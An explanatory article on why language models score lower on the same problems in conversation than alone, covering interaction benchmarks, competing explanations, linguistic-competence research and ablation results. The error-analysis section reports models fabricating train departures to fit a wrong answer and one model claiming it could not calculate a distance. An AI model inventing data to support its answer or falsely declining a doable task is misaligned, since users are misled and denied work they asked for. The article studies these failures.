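# The gap between how well language models reason alone and how well they use that reasoning in interaction

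## Reasoning alone and reasoning in interaction

Large language models often solve a problem when they receive all of it in one message, but fail on the same problem when it comes up in conversation, arrives in pieces, or requires a partner's help. Researchers measure this gap by giving a model the same problem in both settings and comparing the scores. The gap is often large, and researchers disagree about its cause.

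A language model takes in text and writes a likely continuation, having learned from a vast amount of writing what tends to follow what. Each turn of a conversation consists of a user's message and the model's reply. The model's context is everything it reads before writing its next reply, including any standing instructions, the user's messages so far, and its own earlier replies. The model usually has no other memory of the conversation, and a mistake in its second reply is still in the context when it writes its fifth. A chain of thought is the working a model writes out to reach an answer. Developers train a reasoning model, mostly by rewarding correct answers to checkable problems, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models.

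### Solo reasoning in late 2026

The best current models are very strong on problems that state everything at the start and involve nobody else. One example is ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be hard for machines and easy for people, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training. In November 2026, *Results*, a running table from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable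 5.2*.

A newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, places the model in unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to act step by step, though still without a partner. The score depends heavily on how much of its earlier work the model can keep under the software that connects it to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next.

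Tests of interaction have used older models. The best-known one, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), covered fifteen, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The strongest models in a March 2026 study were from the same generation as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), finished in late September, the strongest models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The last two score 84.6% and 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2, well below the November leaders, all of which came out after the study.

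So an old result may overstate today's problem, but better solo reasoning has not necessarily solved it. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared five models. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell least when the same instructions came in pieces.

### The paired design

A low score in conversation is weak evidence of a gap by itself, since the problems may be hard in any setting. The relevant studies therefore compare the same model on the same problems, with the same scoring, and change only whether it works alone or in interaction.

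In one of Laban and colleagues' problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the solo version, the model gets all of this information at once. In the other version, a *simulated user*, a second language model playing the part of a person, first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. It then gives the rate, the target and the melting one at a time. Researchers call splitting up an instruction this way *sharding*. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will say three hours. The test measures whether it corrects that answer once it is told about the melting.

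The *solo score* is a model's score when it gets the whole problem in one message and works alone. The *interactive score* is its score on the same problem in a dialogue, over several turns, or with a partner. The *interaction gap* is the solo score minus the interactive score.

The comparison is fair only if the problem is equivalent in both settings. Splitting a problem into pieces could damage it, for example, and the gap would then reflect bad editing. Laban and colleagues checked for this by giving models all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. The models kept 95.1% of their solo score on average, so the rewording can account for only a small part of the loss.

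Scoring is harder to match exactly. In the same study, a conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so the model could make several attempts, while Chen and colleagues counted only the final reply. Several attempts should raise the interactive score, so if anything the earlier study understates the gap. Chen and colleagues also allowed models 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply in the dialogue but only 1,000 in the solo version, which should also have favoured the dialogue. But for the commercial models the limit included the chain of thought, and 1,000 tokens is not much for a model trained to reason at length, so neither score necessarily shows the best those models can do.

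### Points and percentages

If a model scores 90% alone and 65% in conversation, the gap is 25 percentage points, or about 28% of the solo score. These two measures can rank the same results very differently, as the table shows. Two of the table's rows come from *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), in which the simulated user reveals details gradually, changes some of them, and switches between related tasks.

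| Test | Solo score | Interactive score | Gap in points | Gap relative to solo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues, average for 15 models | 90% | 65% | 25 | 27.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, average for 8 models | 91.7% | 55.4% | 36.3 | 39.6% |
| Tack and colleagues, GPT-5.5, school mathematics | 99.0% | 80.5% | 18.5 | 18.7% |
| Tack and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2, search questions | 36.0% | 15.0% | 21 | 58.3% |

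GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 lose a similar number of points in interaction, but DeepSeek's loss is three times as large relative to its solo score, because that score is much lower. A model with a low solo score can't lose many points, and even a small loss can be a large percentage of that score.

Laban and colleagues report a fall from 90% to 65% in their introduction, a relative drop of 28%, but their abstract gives an average drop of 39%. The larger figure is the mean of the relative drops calculated separately for each task. GPT-4.1's average score over the six tasks, for example, falls from 76.2 to 49.0, a loss of 27.2 points, or 35.7% of its solo average. Averaging its six relative drops instead gives 38.2%. Much of the difference comes from the summary-writing task, where GPT-4.1 lost only 13 points but had started at 26.5. That is a relative drop of about half, and it counts as much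 in the average as the drop on any other task.

### Four explanations

A gap can have several causes, and the size of the gap does not reveal which one is at work.

The model may be able to carry out the steps but not do so in a conversation, a possibly we can call *unused reasoning*. If so, its replies in dialogue should show little or no working, and its score should recover when it is made to write out the steps within the same dialogue. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) found the first pattern. Models acting as travel assistants wrote much shorter replies than they did to the same questions in isolation, and often answered first and justified the answer afterwards, even when nobody had asked them to be brief. Adding an instruction to take more time over reasoning helped some models but left most of the gap in place. However, it didn't make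 the replies any longer, so it probably never got the models to reason more, in which case the explanation hasn't been properly tested.

*Context burden* is the explanation that models do worse in interaction because the input is longer and messier. If that is right, scores should fall with longer input even without a partner, and tidying the input should bring them back up. The first prediction holds in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), where the performance of five models dropped by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, although the models could find every relevant fact in it.

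In an ordinary conversation, however, the content of a model's earlier replies may hurt its performance more than their length does. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. On a sample of 264 conversations, the score rose by 6.9 points. It rose by 6.8 when they repeated the filler until it was as long as the original replies. The effect is modest, since the gain across all 2,973 conversations was 2.7 points, while the five models' interaction gaps ranged from 13.7 to 22.4.

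Another possible cause of the gap is *missing interactive skill*. The model reasons well enough, but it doesn't ask for information it lacks, doesn't check that it and its partner mean the same thing, or loses track of what the partner knows. These abilities are part of what cognitive scientists call functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world. This explanation is supported if a model succeeds when it has all the material itself, however scattered, but fails when a partner holds half of it.

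Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, made that comparison with mazes. A model gets either the whole map, two copies with different halves blanked out, or one of those copies while a second instance of the same model gets the other. If the score falls when one model has to combine two partial maps, the model has trouble piecing information together, which is a form of context burden. If it falls further when the partial maps are split between two instances, the conversation between them causes the further drop. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two partial maps, and nearly all did worse with a partner. In one exchange between two instances of Grok 3, one gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row.

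Without the middle condition, such results are hard to interpret. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of mazes when given the full map, but its success rate falls close to zero when agents exchange messages without restriction. The paper suggests that long or noisy messages are hard for the next agent to use, so the drop could come from context burden as easily as from a lack of skill.

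The remaining possibility is *insufficient information*: the request is ambiguous, and no solver, human or machine, could do better than guess. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put the case formally. Let *C* be the conversation so far, *I* the user's intent, and *R* the reply. Then

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*),

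where the sum runs over everything the user might want. P(*R* | *I*) stands for the model's ability to do a task once it knows what the task is, and P(*I* | *C*) for how well the conversation pins the task down. If two readings are equally likely, a model that executes both perfectly will still be wrong half the time. Making it larger won't help, they argue, because the missing detail isn't in the text. The model falls back on what a typical user would want.

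If Liu and colleagues are right, strong models should lose about as much performance as weak ones, a careful human reading the same transcript should make the same mistakes, and supplying the missing detail should restore performance. For the first prediction, they cite Laban and colleagues' results, which they read as a relative loss of about 60% in models of every size. That figure appears to be the share of performance the models kept, which ranges from 50.5% to 66.1% in the original table. The share is still roughly constant across models, but this is weak evidence for the explanation, since models trained in similar ways could also share a flaw.

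A more serious problem with insufficient information as an explanation is that the user has normally supplied every piece by the end of one of these conversations. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained fairly small models to respond to a request scattered across a conversation as they already did to the complete request, which brought them to between 92% and 100% of their solo performance. Training could not have done that if the necessary facts had been absent. Insufficient information is still a good explanation when the missing details never turn up, or early in a conversation before the user has supplied them.

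The explanations overlap in that last case. When the model answers "three hours" before the simulated user has mentioned the melting snowballs, it lacks a fact. But the user chooses which piece of information to give next based on the conversation, so a question about losses would probably have brought the fact out. A wrong guess is best counted as missing interactive skill if somebody was there to answer a question, and as insufficient information if not. The guess also stays in the context for the rest of the conversation, where it can become a burden.

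## Formal and functional linguistic competence

A lack of interactive skill can explain the gap only if conversation takes more than solving the problem and writing good sentences. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024), a widely cited account of what else it takes, divides the abilities behind language use into two kinds.

*Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not. They say "the keys to the cabinet are" even though the nearest noun is singular, and they accept "a beautiful five days" even though "a" doesn't normally go with a plural.

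*Functional linguistic competence* covers the other abilities people need to do things with language. Mahowald and colleagues discuss four: formal reasoning, which includes logic, mathematics and solving unfamiliar problems; world knowledge; situation modelling, or keeping track of people, objects and events as a story or conversation unfolds; and social reasoning, or working out what other people think and intend. None of these is specific to language; a chess player, for example, can reason without speaking.

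The distinction helps prevent two mistakes. People tend to assume that a fluent speaker must be a good thinker, which leads them to overrate chatbots. Some critics make the reverse mistake and conclude from a model's bad reasoning that it has learned nothing about language.

### The evidence from brains

The case for two kinds of competence comes from neuroscience. Brain scans show that a set of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, becomes active when people read, hear or produce sentences. This *language network* responds little or not at all when the same people do arithmetic, read computer code or think about other people's beliefs. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, describe two other networks that support such tasks. The multiple demand network responds to many kinds of hard problem, including mathematics,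 and the theory of mind network responds when people reason about what others think.

A brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes a case in which the language network is active during a nonverbal task that does not require it. To learn whether a task depends on language, researchers study people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Some people with severe aphasia can barely speak or understand a sentence, yet they still play chess, do arithmetic and handle complicated social situations.

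In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) used both methods to study logic. Healthy volunteers worked out the rule that turns one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. They also judged whether conclusions followed from premises and looked for the odd one out among geometric patterns. The language network responded little or no more to each task than to an easier version that needed less inference. Two people with severe aphasia, whose understanding of sentences was at or below chance, scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a standard test of reasoning about visual patterns.

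The brain areas engaged in reasoning also depended on the task. Finding a rule engaged the multiple demand network, while judging an argument engaged areas outside both that network and the language network.

### The verdict on the models of 2023

In a paper first circulated in 2023, when GPT-4 was new, Mahowald and colleagues judged that models were close to human level in formal competence, at least in English. On BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, a model trained on about as much language as a child hears scored 86%, against 89% for people.

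Functional competence was much less consistent. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three digits, and GPT-4 did well only when the numbers were small. Models also lost track of situations, for instance by writing that Arthur had no dog and then giving the dog's colour. Some researchers claimed that models had mastered theory of mind, based on tests using stories in which someone moves an object while another character is away, but scores fell below chance when other researchers added a sentence in which the absent character learns where the object is.

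This no longer describes how well models reason. But Mahowald and colleagues left open the possibility that models trained on language could acquire functional competence. They pointed out that people express much of their knowledge and reasoning in words, so a model can learn a lot of it from text. They doubted that predicting the next word would be enough, and noted that developers were already turning to training aimed at particular abilities. Reasoning models, which are trained with rewards for correct answers, fit that pattern.

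Later work also supports the idea that language models learn grammar more easily than social reasoning. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed the open model OLMo 2 through its training. The model passed 80% on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion before it stayed above chance on stories about false beliefs.

### A split inside functional competence

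The interaction gap lies within functional competence, which includes reasoning, so the distinction between formal and functional competence doesn't explain it. A model that solves a problem given in one message but fails on it in conversation has formal competence and at least one of the functional abilities. If it lacks an ability, the likely candidates are situation modelling and social reasoning, or the capacity to use them together with formal reasoning.

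In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such a split inside six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Fedorenko, who helped propose the original distinction, is also an author of this study. It covered 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, a small unit of the network, the researchers estimated how much the answer would change if they replaced the neuron's activity on one problem with its activity on the other. They kept the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task.

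Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Interfering with one task's neurons reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The contrast was smaller for social reasoning, at 7.9% against 2.0%. GPT-2, an old model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else.

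If formal and social reasoning depend on largely different neurons, training could plausibly improve one without changing the other much. Han and colleagues did not test this, and none of their six models was a reasoning model. Their social tasks were also single questions, such as how Ali feels after winning a competition. A model could answer all of them correctly and still be poor at conversation, where it has to decide for itself when somebody's state of mind matters.

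### What conversation adds

Mahowald and colleagues list an individual's abilities. Two older theories describe how people use those abilities when they talk to each other.

At half past five, Ana asks Ben, "Can we still make the 6:10?" The town's two stations, Central and Park Street, are 20 and 35 minutes away. They could catch a 6:10 train from either, so the answer to the problem is yes. Ben says, "I haven't packed." Ana suggests the 6:40. "From Central?" he asks. "No, Park Street," she says, and he says okay.

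Ana understands Ben's first reply as a no, although it doesn't mention trains. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Listeners assume that speakers cooperate by trying to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the conversation needs. Ben's remark is relevant only if packing will make them late. He can expect Ana to see that, so she concludes that this is what he means. Grice called a meaning conveyed in this way an *implicature*. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as Ben could have done by adding that packing would take two minutes. To understand him, Ana therefore has to know English and the timetable, and also consider why he would say this in reply to her question.

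The question about Central serves a different purpose, which is grounding. "Grounding in Communication" (1991), by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, treats conversation as a joint action, like a duet. In their account, a contribution is complete only when the speaker has presented an utterance and the partner has given some evidence of understanding it, such as a nod, an "okay" or a fitting next remark. *Grounding* is the process by which the two reach the shared belief that they understand each other well enough for their current purposes. If Ben had assumed Central and said nothing, he would have planned to leave by 6:20, but they have to leave by 6:05 to catch the train from Park Street. They would have missed it even though his arithmetic was correct.

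Ana could have prevented the confusion by naming the station at the start. Clark and Brennan would not call her careless, because they argue that partners try to minimise their combined effort, not each person's own. It often takes less effort overall to say something short and let the other person ask. On this view, an underspecified request, one that leaves out information needed for a correct answer, is a normal way to start, and it works because the speaker expects the partner to ask when necessary. A model that fills in the missing station and answers at once does not ask the question the speaker was relying on.

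Grice's kind of inference fits fairly well under social reasoning, where Mahowald and colleagues discuss it. They report that models of the time were already close to human level at interpreting metaphors and polite lies, but weaker on sarcasm and jokes. Grounding fits less well. It requires a speaker to notice a possible misunderstanding and use a turn to address it, and a test that asks what a sentence means can't measure that. A model could recognise, if asked, that "the 6:40" is ambiguous, and still never bring it up. This resembles the difference between literal theory of mind, which is predicting what a partner will do, and functional theory of mind, which is acting well on that prediction.

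### Circuits for formal and functional tasks

Mahowald and colleagues also speculated that models might need separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence, as the brain has. Developers could build this separation in, or it might emerge during training. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) checked whether the separation had already emerged.

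They compared circuits. If a model is viewed as a network of connected components, a circuit is the smallest part of that network that can do a given task by itself. To find one, the researchers started with two inputs that call for different answers, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which needs "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which needs "is". They estimated how much each connection matters by multiplying how much the sending component's signal changes between the inputs by how sensitive the model's preference for the right verb is to what the receiving component gets. They then ranked the connections and added them in order, starting with the most important, until the circuit was good enough.

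"Good enough" has an exact meaning here. The researchers run the model on the first input but feed every connection outside the circuit with signals from the second. If *m* is the score of the intact model, *b* its score when all the signals come from the second input, and *c* the score with only the circuit intact, then the circuit's faithfulness is

*F* = (*c* − *b*) / (*m* − *b*).

Hanna and colleagues required at least 0.85, using 500 examples for each task. The circuits were small, ranging from 0.71% of the model's connections for subject–verb agreement to 3% for a task about coloured objects.

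The five formal tasks were subject–verb agreement, matching pronouns to gender, choosing between "ever" and "never", naming the category a thing belongs to, and forming plurals of invented words. The functional tasks were working out who received an object, remembering which box holds what, remembering an object's colour, choosing a year later than a given one, and recalling capital cities. The models were Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2, Mistral and OLMo, in versions that had 2 to 8 billion parameters and were trained only to predict the next word.

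The researchers measured similarity in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness is how well the circuit for one task performs another.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

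Measured by overlap, the models' circuits show no counterpart of the brain's language network. Formal circuits share little with functional ones, but they share hardly more with each other. Much of what all the circuits share is a backbone of general-purpose components running through the whole model, and removing it lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Cross-task faithfulness suggests more of a division. Formal circuits perform poorly on other formal tasks and even worse on functional ones, and this pattern was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or single neurons.

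Overlap is a crude measure because it gives a connection that is vital to both tasks the same weight as one that barely matters to either. It also depends on the circuits' sizes. Even if the agreement circuit lay entirely inside the coloured-objects circuit, their overlap could not exceed about 0.24. Hanna and colleagues therefore also regard cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure, since a circuit does well on another task only if it contains the parts that matter most for that task.

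Neither measure reveals much about the interaction gap. A circuit explains how a model succeeds at a task, so the researchers needed tasks the models could do. They left out social reasoning because models were generally poor at it. Every task also ends with the choice of a single next word, and the method can't yet trace what goes wrong over five turns of conversation. Two mechanisms can also be distinct even if one of them works badly.

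Han and colleagues object that "functional" groups abilities that the brain handles separately, which could hide divisions among them. Their language tasks shared neurons, unlike the formal tasks in the circuit study, which may be because their models were much larger. But three of their eight language tasks tested the same rule, the agreement between words like "this" or "these" and the noun that follows, so some of the sharing was to be expected.

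### Objections to the distinction

Some researchers question whether language and thought are so separate. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* reports that people with severe language deficits also reasoned worse. The usual reply is that strokes damage neighbouring brain areas as well. In *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, for example, some people with severe difficulty finding words also had trouble sorting objects by a single feature, but others did not. In scans of healthy adults, sorting activated the multiple demand network, which controls attention and effort, so damage there may explain the impaired cases. A few people who reason well with almost no language are stronger evidence than many who have lost both abilities, because a large stroke can easily impair both.

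Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) point out in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* that systems that are separate in an adult brain need not have developed separately. Kean and colleagues largely grant this, since they limit their conclusion to mature brains and leave open whether children need language to learn to reason. The question of development matters more for language models because they learned from text.

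Leivada and colleagues also deny that models have formal competence. In their examples, ChatGPT misses agreement errors and defends its judgement with explanations no human speaker would give. However, explaining a rule is a different skill from following it. The small models in the circuit study, which were not trained to answer questions, preferred the correct verb form in 92% to 98% of cases.

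Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, uses the success of language models to argue for language as a medium of thought. He observes that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language. He thinks this is because language is so compressed. Half a minute of poor-quality video takes up almost as much storage as *War and Peace*, so a system that predicts words has far less irrelevant detail to deal with. This is a good explanation of why text works so well for machines, but Rothschild leaves open how far language shapes human thought. His explanation is also compatible with Mahowald and colleagues' view that models can learn non-linguistic abilities from language.

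The issue is more pressing for reasoning models, since they do much of their visible reasoning in words. In 2025 de Varda, Fedorenko and others reported that these models tend to write the longest chains of thought on the problems that take people longest. Several critics questioned what such a correlation reveals. The group replied in part that a chain of thought can track human effort without being a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) adds that changing the reasoning budget of two models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family did not change how closely their effort matched that of people. All of these findings concern problems solved alone, and a model whose effort matches people's on such problems could still be poor at judging when to ask a question.

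Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Large Language Models*. A person with aphasia can show thought without language by composing music, but a language model receives every test as text, so a wrong answer might reflect the wording and not the reasoning. Later experiments partly address this. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for bare sums and for repeating random tokens also overlapped little with those for formal tasks. When Han and colleagues disabled neurons important for language, the models made grammatical errors but mostly kept reasoning correctly.

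Van Dijk and colleagues also doubt that one could find "real" understanding by looking inside a model. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they argue that we attribute understanding to people because this helps us predict their behaviour, and that we should ask when the same attribution is useful for a model. We can measure the interaction gap without deciding whether a model understands, because the gap is a difference between scores. But it matters to anyone who takes their view. If a person explains a problem correctly, we expect them to cope when a friend brings it up in pieces over dinner. The same expectation will often be wrong for a model with a large interaction gap.

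## The same problem alone and inside a dialogue

The design of BOULDER, the benchmark Kartáč and colleagues used in their study of travel assistants, rules out some possible causes of the gap. The model has all the facts it needs, the researchers wrote the earlier turns for both speakers, and the model only has to answer the last question. If it still does worse than on the same question alone, the cause can't be insufficient information or its own earlier mistakes. A lack of interactive skill is also an unlikely cause, because the model doesn't need to ask anything.

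### Eight tasks about a trip to Cambridge

BOULDER has eight tasks with 100 problems each. Models price train tickets and hotel rooms for a group, find the last train that arrives before sunset, work out how often trains run, and list the restaurants open during a given period. They also calculate the distance between two venues, check whether one is in a given direction from another, and plan the shortest walk around several.

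In the solo version, the model gets the question and the data in a single message. In the dialogue version, it first reads instructions for acting as a travel assistant and descriptions of seven tools for searching and booking. It then reads a scripted conversation in which the assistant looks up the same data before the user asks the question in the last message.

In one problem, the user asks for trains from Stevenage to Cambridge, and then for the last one that arrives before sunset, which is at 17:48. Trains arrive at 14:43, 16:43 and 18:43, so the correct answer is the 16:43 arrival. In the dialogue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended the train that arrives at 14:43. It then described the 16:43 arrival as "still before sunset" but didn't change its recommendation. It had solved the same problem when working alone. Solo answers usually contain a long chain of thought, which for this task means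 checking each arrival against sunset before naming a train.

Most tasks count an answer as right or wrong. For distances and train frequencies, an answer with error *E* scores

1 / (1 + *E*/*k*),

where *k* is 500 metres or 5 minutes. An answer that is 500 metres out therefore scores 0.5, and a reply with no answer scores 0.

### The scores

Kartáč and colleagues put most models' solo scores between 0.87 and 0.97. The table averages each model's scores on the eight tasks. All the models date from 2025. (The abstract of the version published in July 2026 counts nine models; these are the eight in the earlier version.)

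| Model | Solo score | Interactive score | Gap in points | Gap relative to solo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.88 | 0.37 | 51 | 58% |
| Command A | 0.87 | 0.38 | 49 | 57% |
| Mistral Small | 0.84 | 0.40 | 44 | 53% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.96 | 0.54 | 42 | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 35 | 38% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 27 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.58 | 22 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 17 | 18% |

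Gemini's measured gap is probably too small. When Gemini worked alone, it often tried to write Python code instead of solving the problem directly, and it scored only 0.33 on ticket prices. It scored 0.97 on that task when the researchers merged the dialogue into one message, so it could do the arithmetic.

The drop varies even more between tasks than between models. Averaged over all eight models, the score for distances falls from 1.00 to 0.22, and for the shortest walk from 0.78 to 0.32. The score for opening hours falls only from 0.93 to 0.83, perhaps partly because leaving out open restaurants doesn't lower the score on that task.

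### How the answers went wrong

Kartáč and colleagues examined cases in which a model was right alone and wrong in the dialogue. In one common pattern, the model answered first and justified the answer afterwards. Asked for the price of a hotel stay, Command A gave a total of £1,024 and then listed charges of £750, £365 and £73. These add up to £1,188, but it wrote that they came to £1,024. A model writes its reply in order, so calculations that come after the answer can't improve it.

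Some models invented data to fit an answer they had already given. Qwen3 30B gave the interval between trains as 30 minutes when it was 60, and then made up every second departure in its list.

Many replies contained no working. Gemini claimed it could not calculate a distance, and DeepSeek asked which hotel the user was staying at, although the conversation had already settled that. Command A scored 0.00 on the distance task, so it almost certainly gave a figure rarely, if ever. Other models took shortcuts. Qwen3 4B ignored the coordinates and decided that one venue was not south of another because both were in the east of the city. Shortcuts and refusals account for most of the gap on the three tasks about places.

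Only one of the common errors looks like a failure of reasoning in the usual sense. Models sometimes had the right facts but applied a rule backwards, as when DeepSeek tried to take 60% off a £28.70 fare by multiplying it by 0.6 instead of 0.4.

These errors fit quite well with the explanation that the model can reason through the problem but doesn't use that reasoning in the dialogue. But a model confused by a long prompt might also guess or refuse, so the errors alone can't rule out the added context as the cause.

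### One change at a time

To find out which features of the dialogue hurt performance, the researchers ran *ablations*, versions of the experiment that each add or remove something. The table shows average scores for five of the models.

| Model | Dialogue | Dialogue without tools | Without tools, in one message | Solo with added turns | Solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
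| Mistral Small | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Removing the tools helped the two smallest models most and made almost no difference to Claude or Qwen3 235B. This gives some support to the context burden explanation, since tool descriptions make the prompt longer. Kartáč and colleagues point out that the tools also add a second task, deciding each time whether to reply or call a tool.

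Merging the user's messages into one raised scores further. The gain was 6 to 21 points over the dialogue without tools, which is the fair comparison because the merged version has no tools either. Adding a few turns of conversation to the isolated problem lowered scores by 15 to 30 points. Nearly half of Claude's loss came from one task, opening hours, where its score fell from 1.00 to 0.25.

A greeting and a couple of short exchanges add very little text, so length can't explain much of the drop. They do put the question further from the data, which may matter. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* reports a similar effect with a different experimental design. Further discussion that changed neither the task nor the answer lowered scores by another 4.43 points on average, and scores fell for all eight models tested.

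Performance can be far worse in long conversations. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of three models fell from roughly 0.6 over the first five turns to roughly 0.1 after turn 20. In dialogues whose questions never got harder, accuracy after turn 20 was between 0.10 and 0.14 with the full history, but between 0.82 and 0.86 when a verified summary replaced it. This is strong evidence for context burden, though a verified summary also removes the need to keep track of the situation.

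In another ablation relevant to unused reasoning, the researchers told models working alone that they were travel assistants and should be friendly and polite. This instruction can make replies much shorter. It lowered the scores of about half the models, but usually not by much. Claude's score fell from 0.94 to 0.91. Qwen3 4B lost about 10 points, mostly because its score on the sunset task fell from 0.95 to 0.29.

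The other is the instruction to take more time over reasoning, which did not make replies longer. The gains that followed it may have had another cause. Claude's score for distances rose from 0.40 to 0.83 with the instruction, but it rose just as much when the researchers instead deleted the parts of the prompt about unrelated bookings. Qwen3 235B rose from 0.40 to 0.75 with either change. DeepSeek's score on the sunset task fell from 0.81 to 0.26 after it was told to think longer.

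Unused reasoning and context burden may be compatible explanations here. A few turns of small talk could be enough to put a model into a conversational style that leaves no room for working through the problem.

### Style and format

If the form of a reply can crowd out reasoning, it should do so even outside a conversation. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested this by asking models to answer math, science and logic problems in formats such as JSON, which other software can read. The request alone lowered the scores of six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) by an average of 3.9 points. Adding software that blocks badly formatted output lowered them by only another 1.6 points.

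Separating the reasoning from the formatting recovered most of the loss. On mathematics, Qwen3 8B lost 8 points when it had to do both in one reply, but only 1 when it answered freely and reformatted the answer afterwards. With a hidden chain of thought it lost nothing, even compared with free answers that also had one. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise found that, across several ways of imposing a format, performance recovers whenever the model can reason freely first, and that models with capacity to spare lose little in any case. Instructions about style can do similar harm. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a template that makes a model reason in steps stops working when the rest of the prompt tells the model to put the conclusion first.

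This is the best evidence that reasoning can go unused because of how a model has to reply, but it may not apply to dialogue. In Lee and colleagues' tests, three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average when they were only asked for a format. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same generation, still lost 17 points in BOULDER.

Brevity sometimes does little harm, and it can even help. When Kartáč and colleagues limited replies in the dialogue to two sentences, scores were often only slightly lower, presumably because the models were already brief. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), instructions to be brief raised large models' accuracy by 26.3 points on problems where they had been doing worse than small models. Small models lost 3.1 points. A short reply is therefore only weak evidence that a model has skipped some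 reasoning.

Conversational framing can also change a model's answers with little effect on its average score. *DialDefer* (2026) reports that this framing shifted five models' judgements towards agreement or disagreement by 15.9 points on average, while accuracy moved by less than 2 points.

### Hidden reasoning in a dialogue

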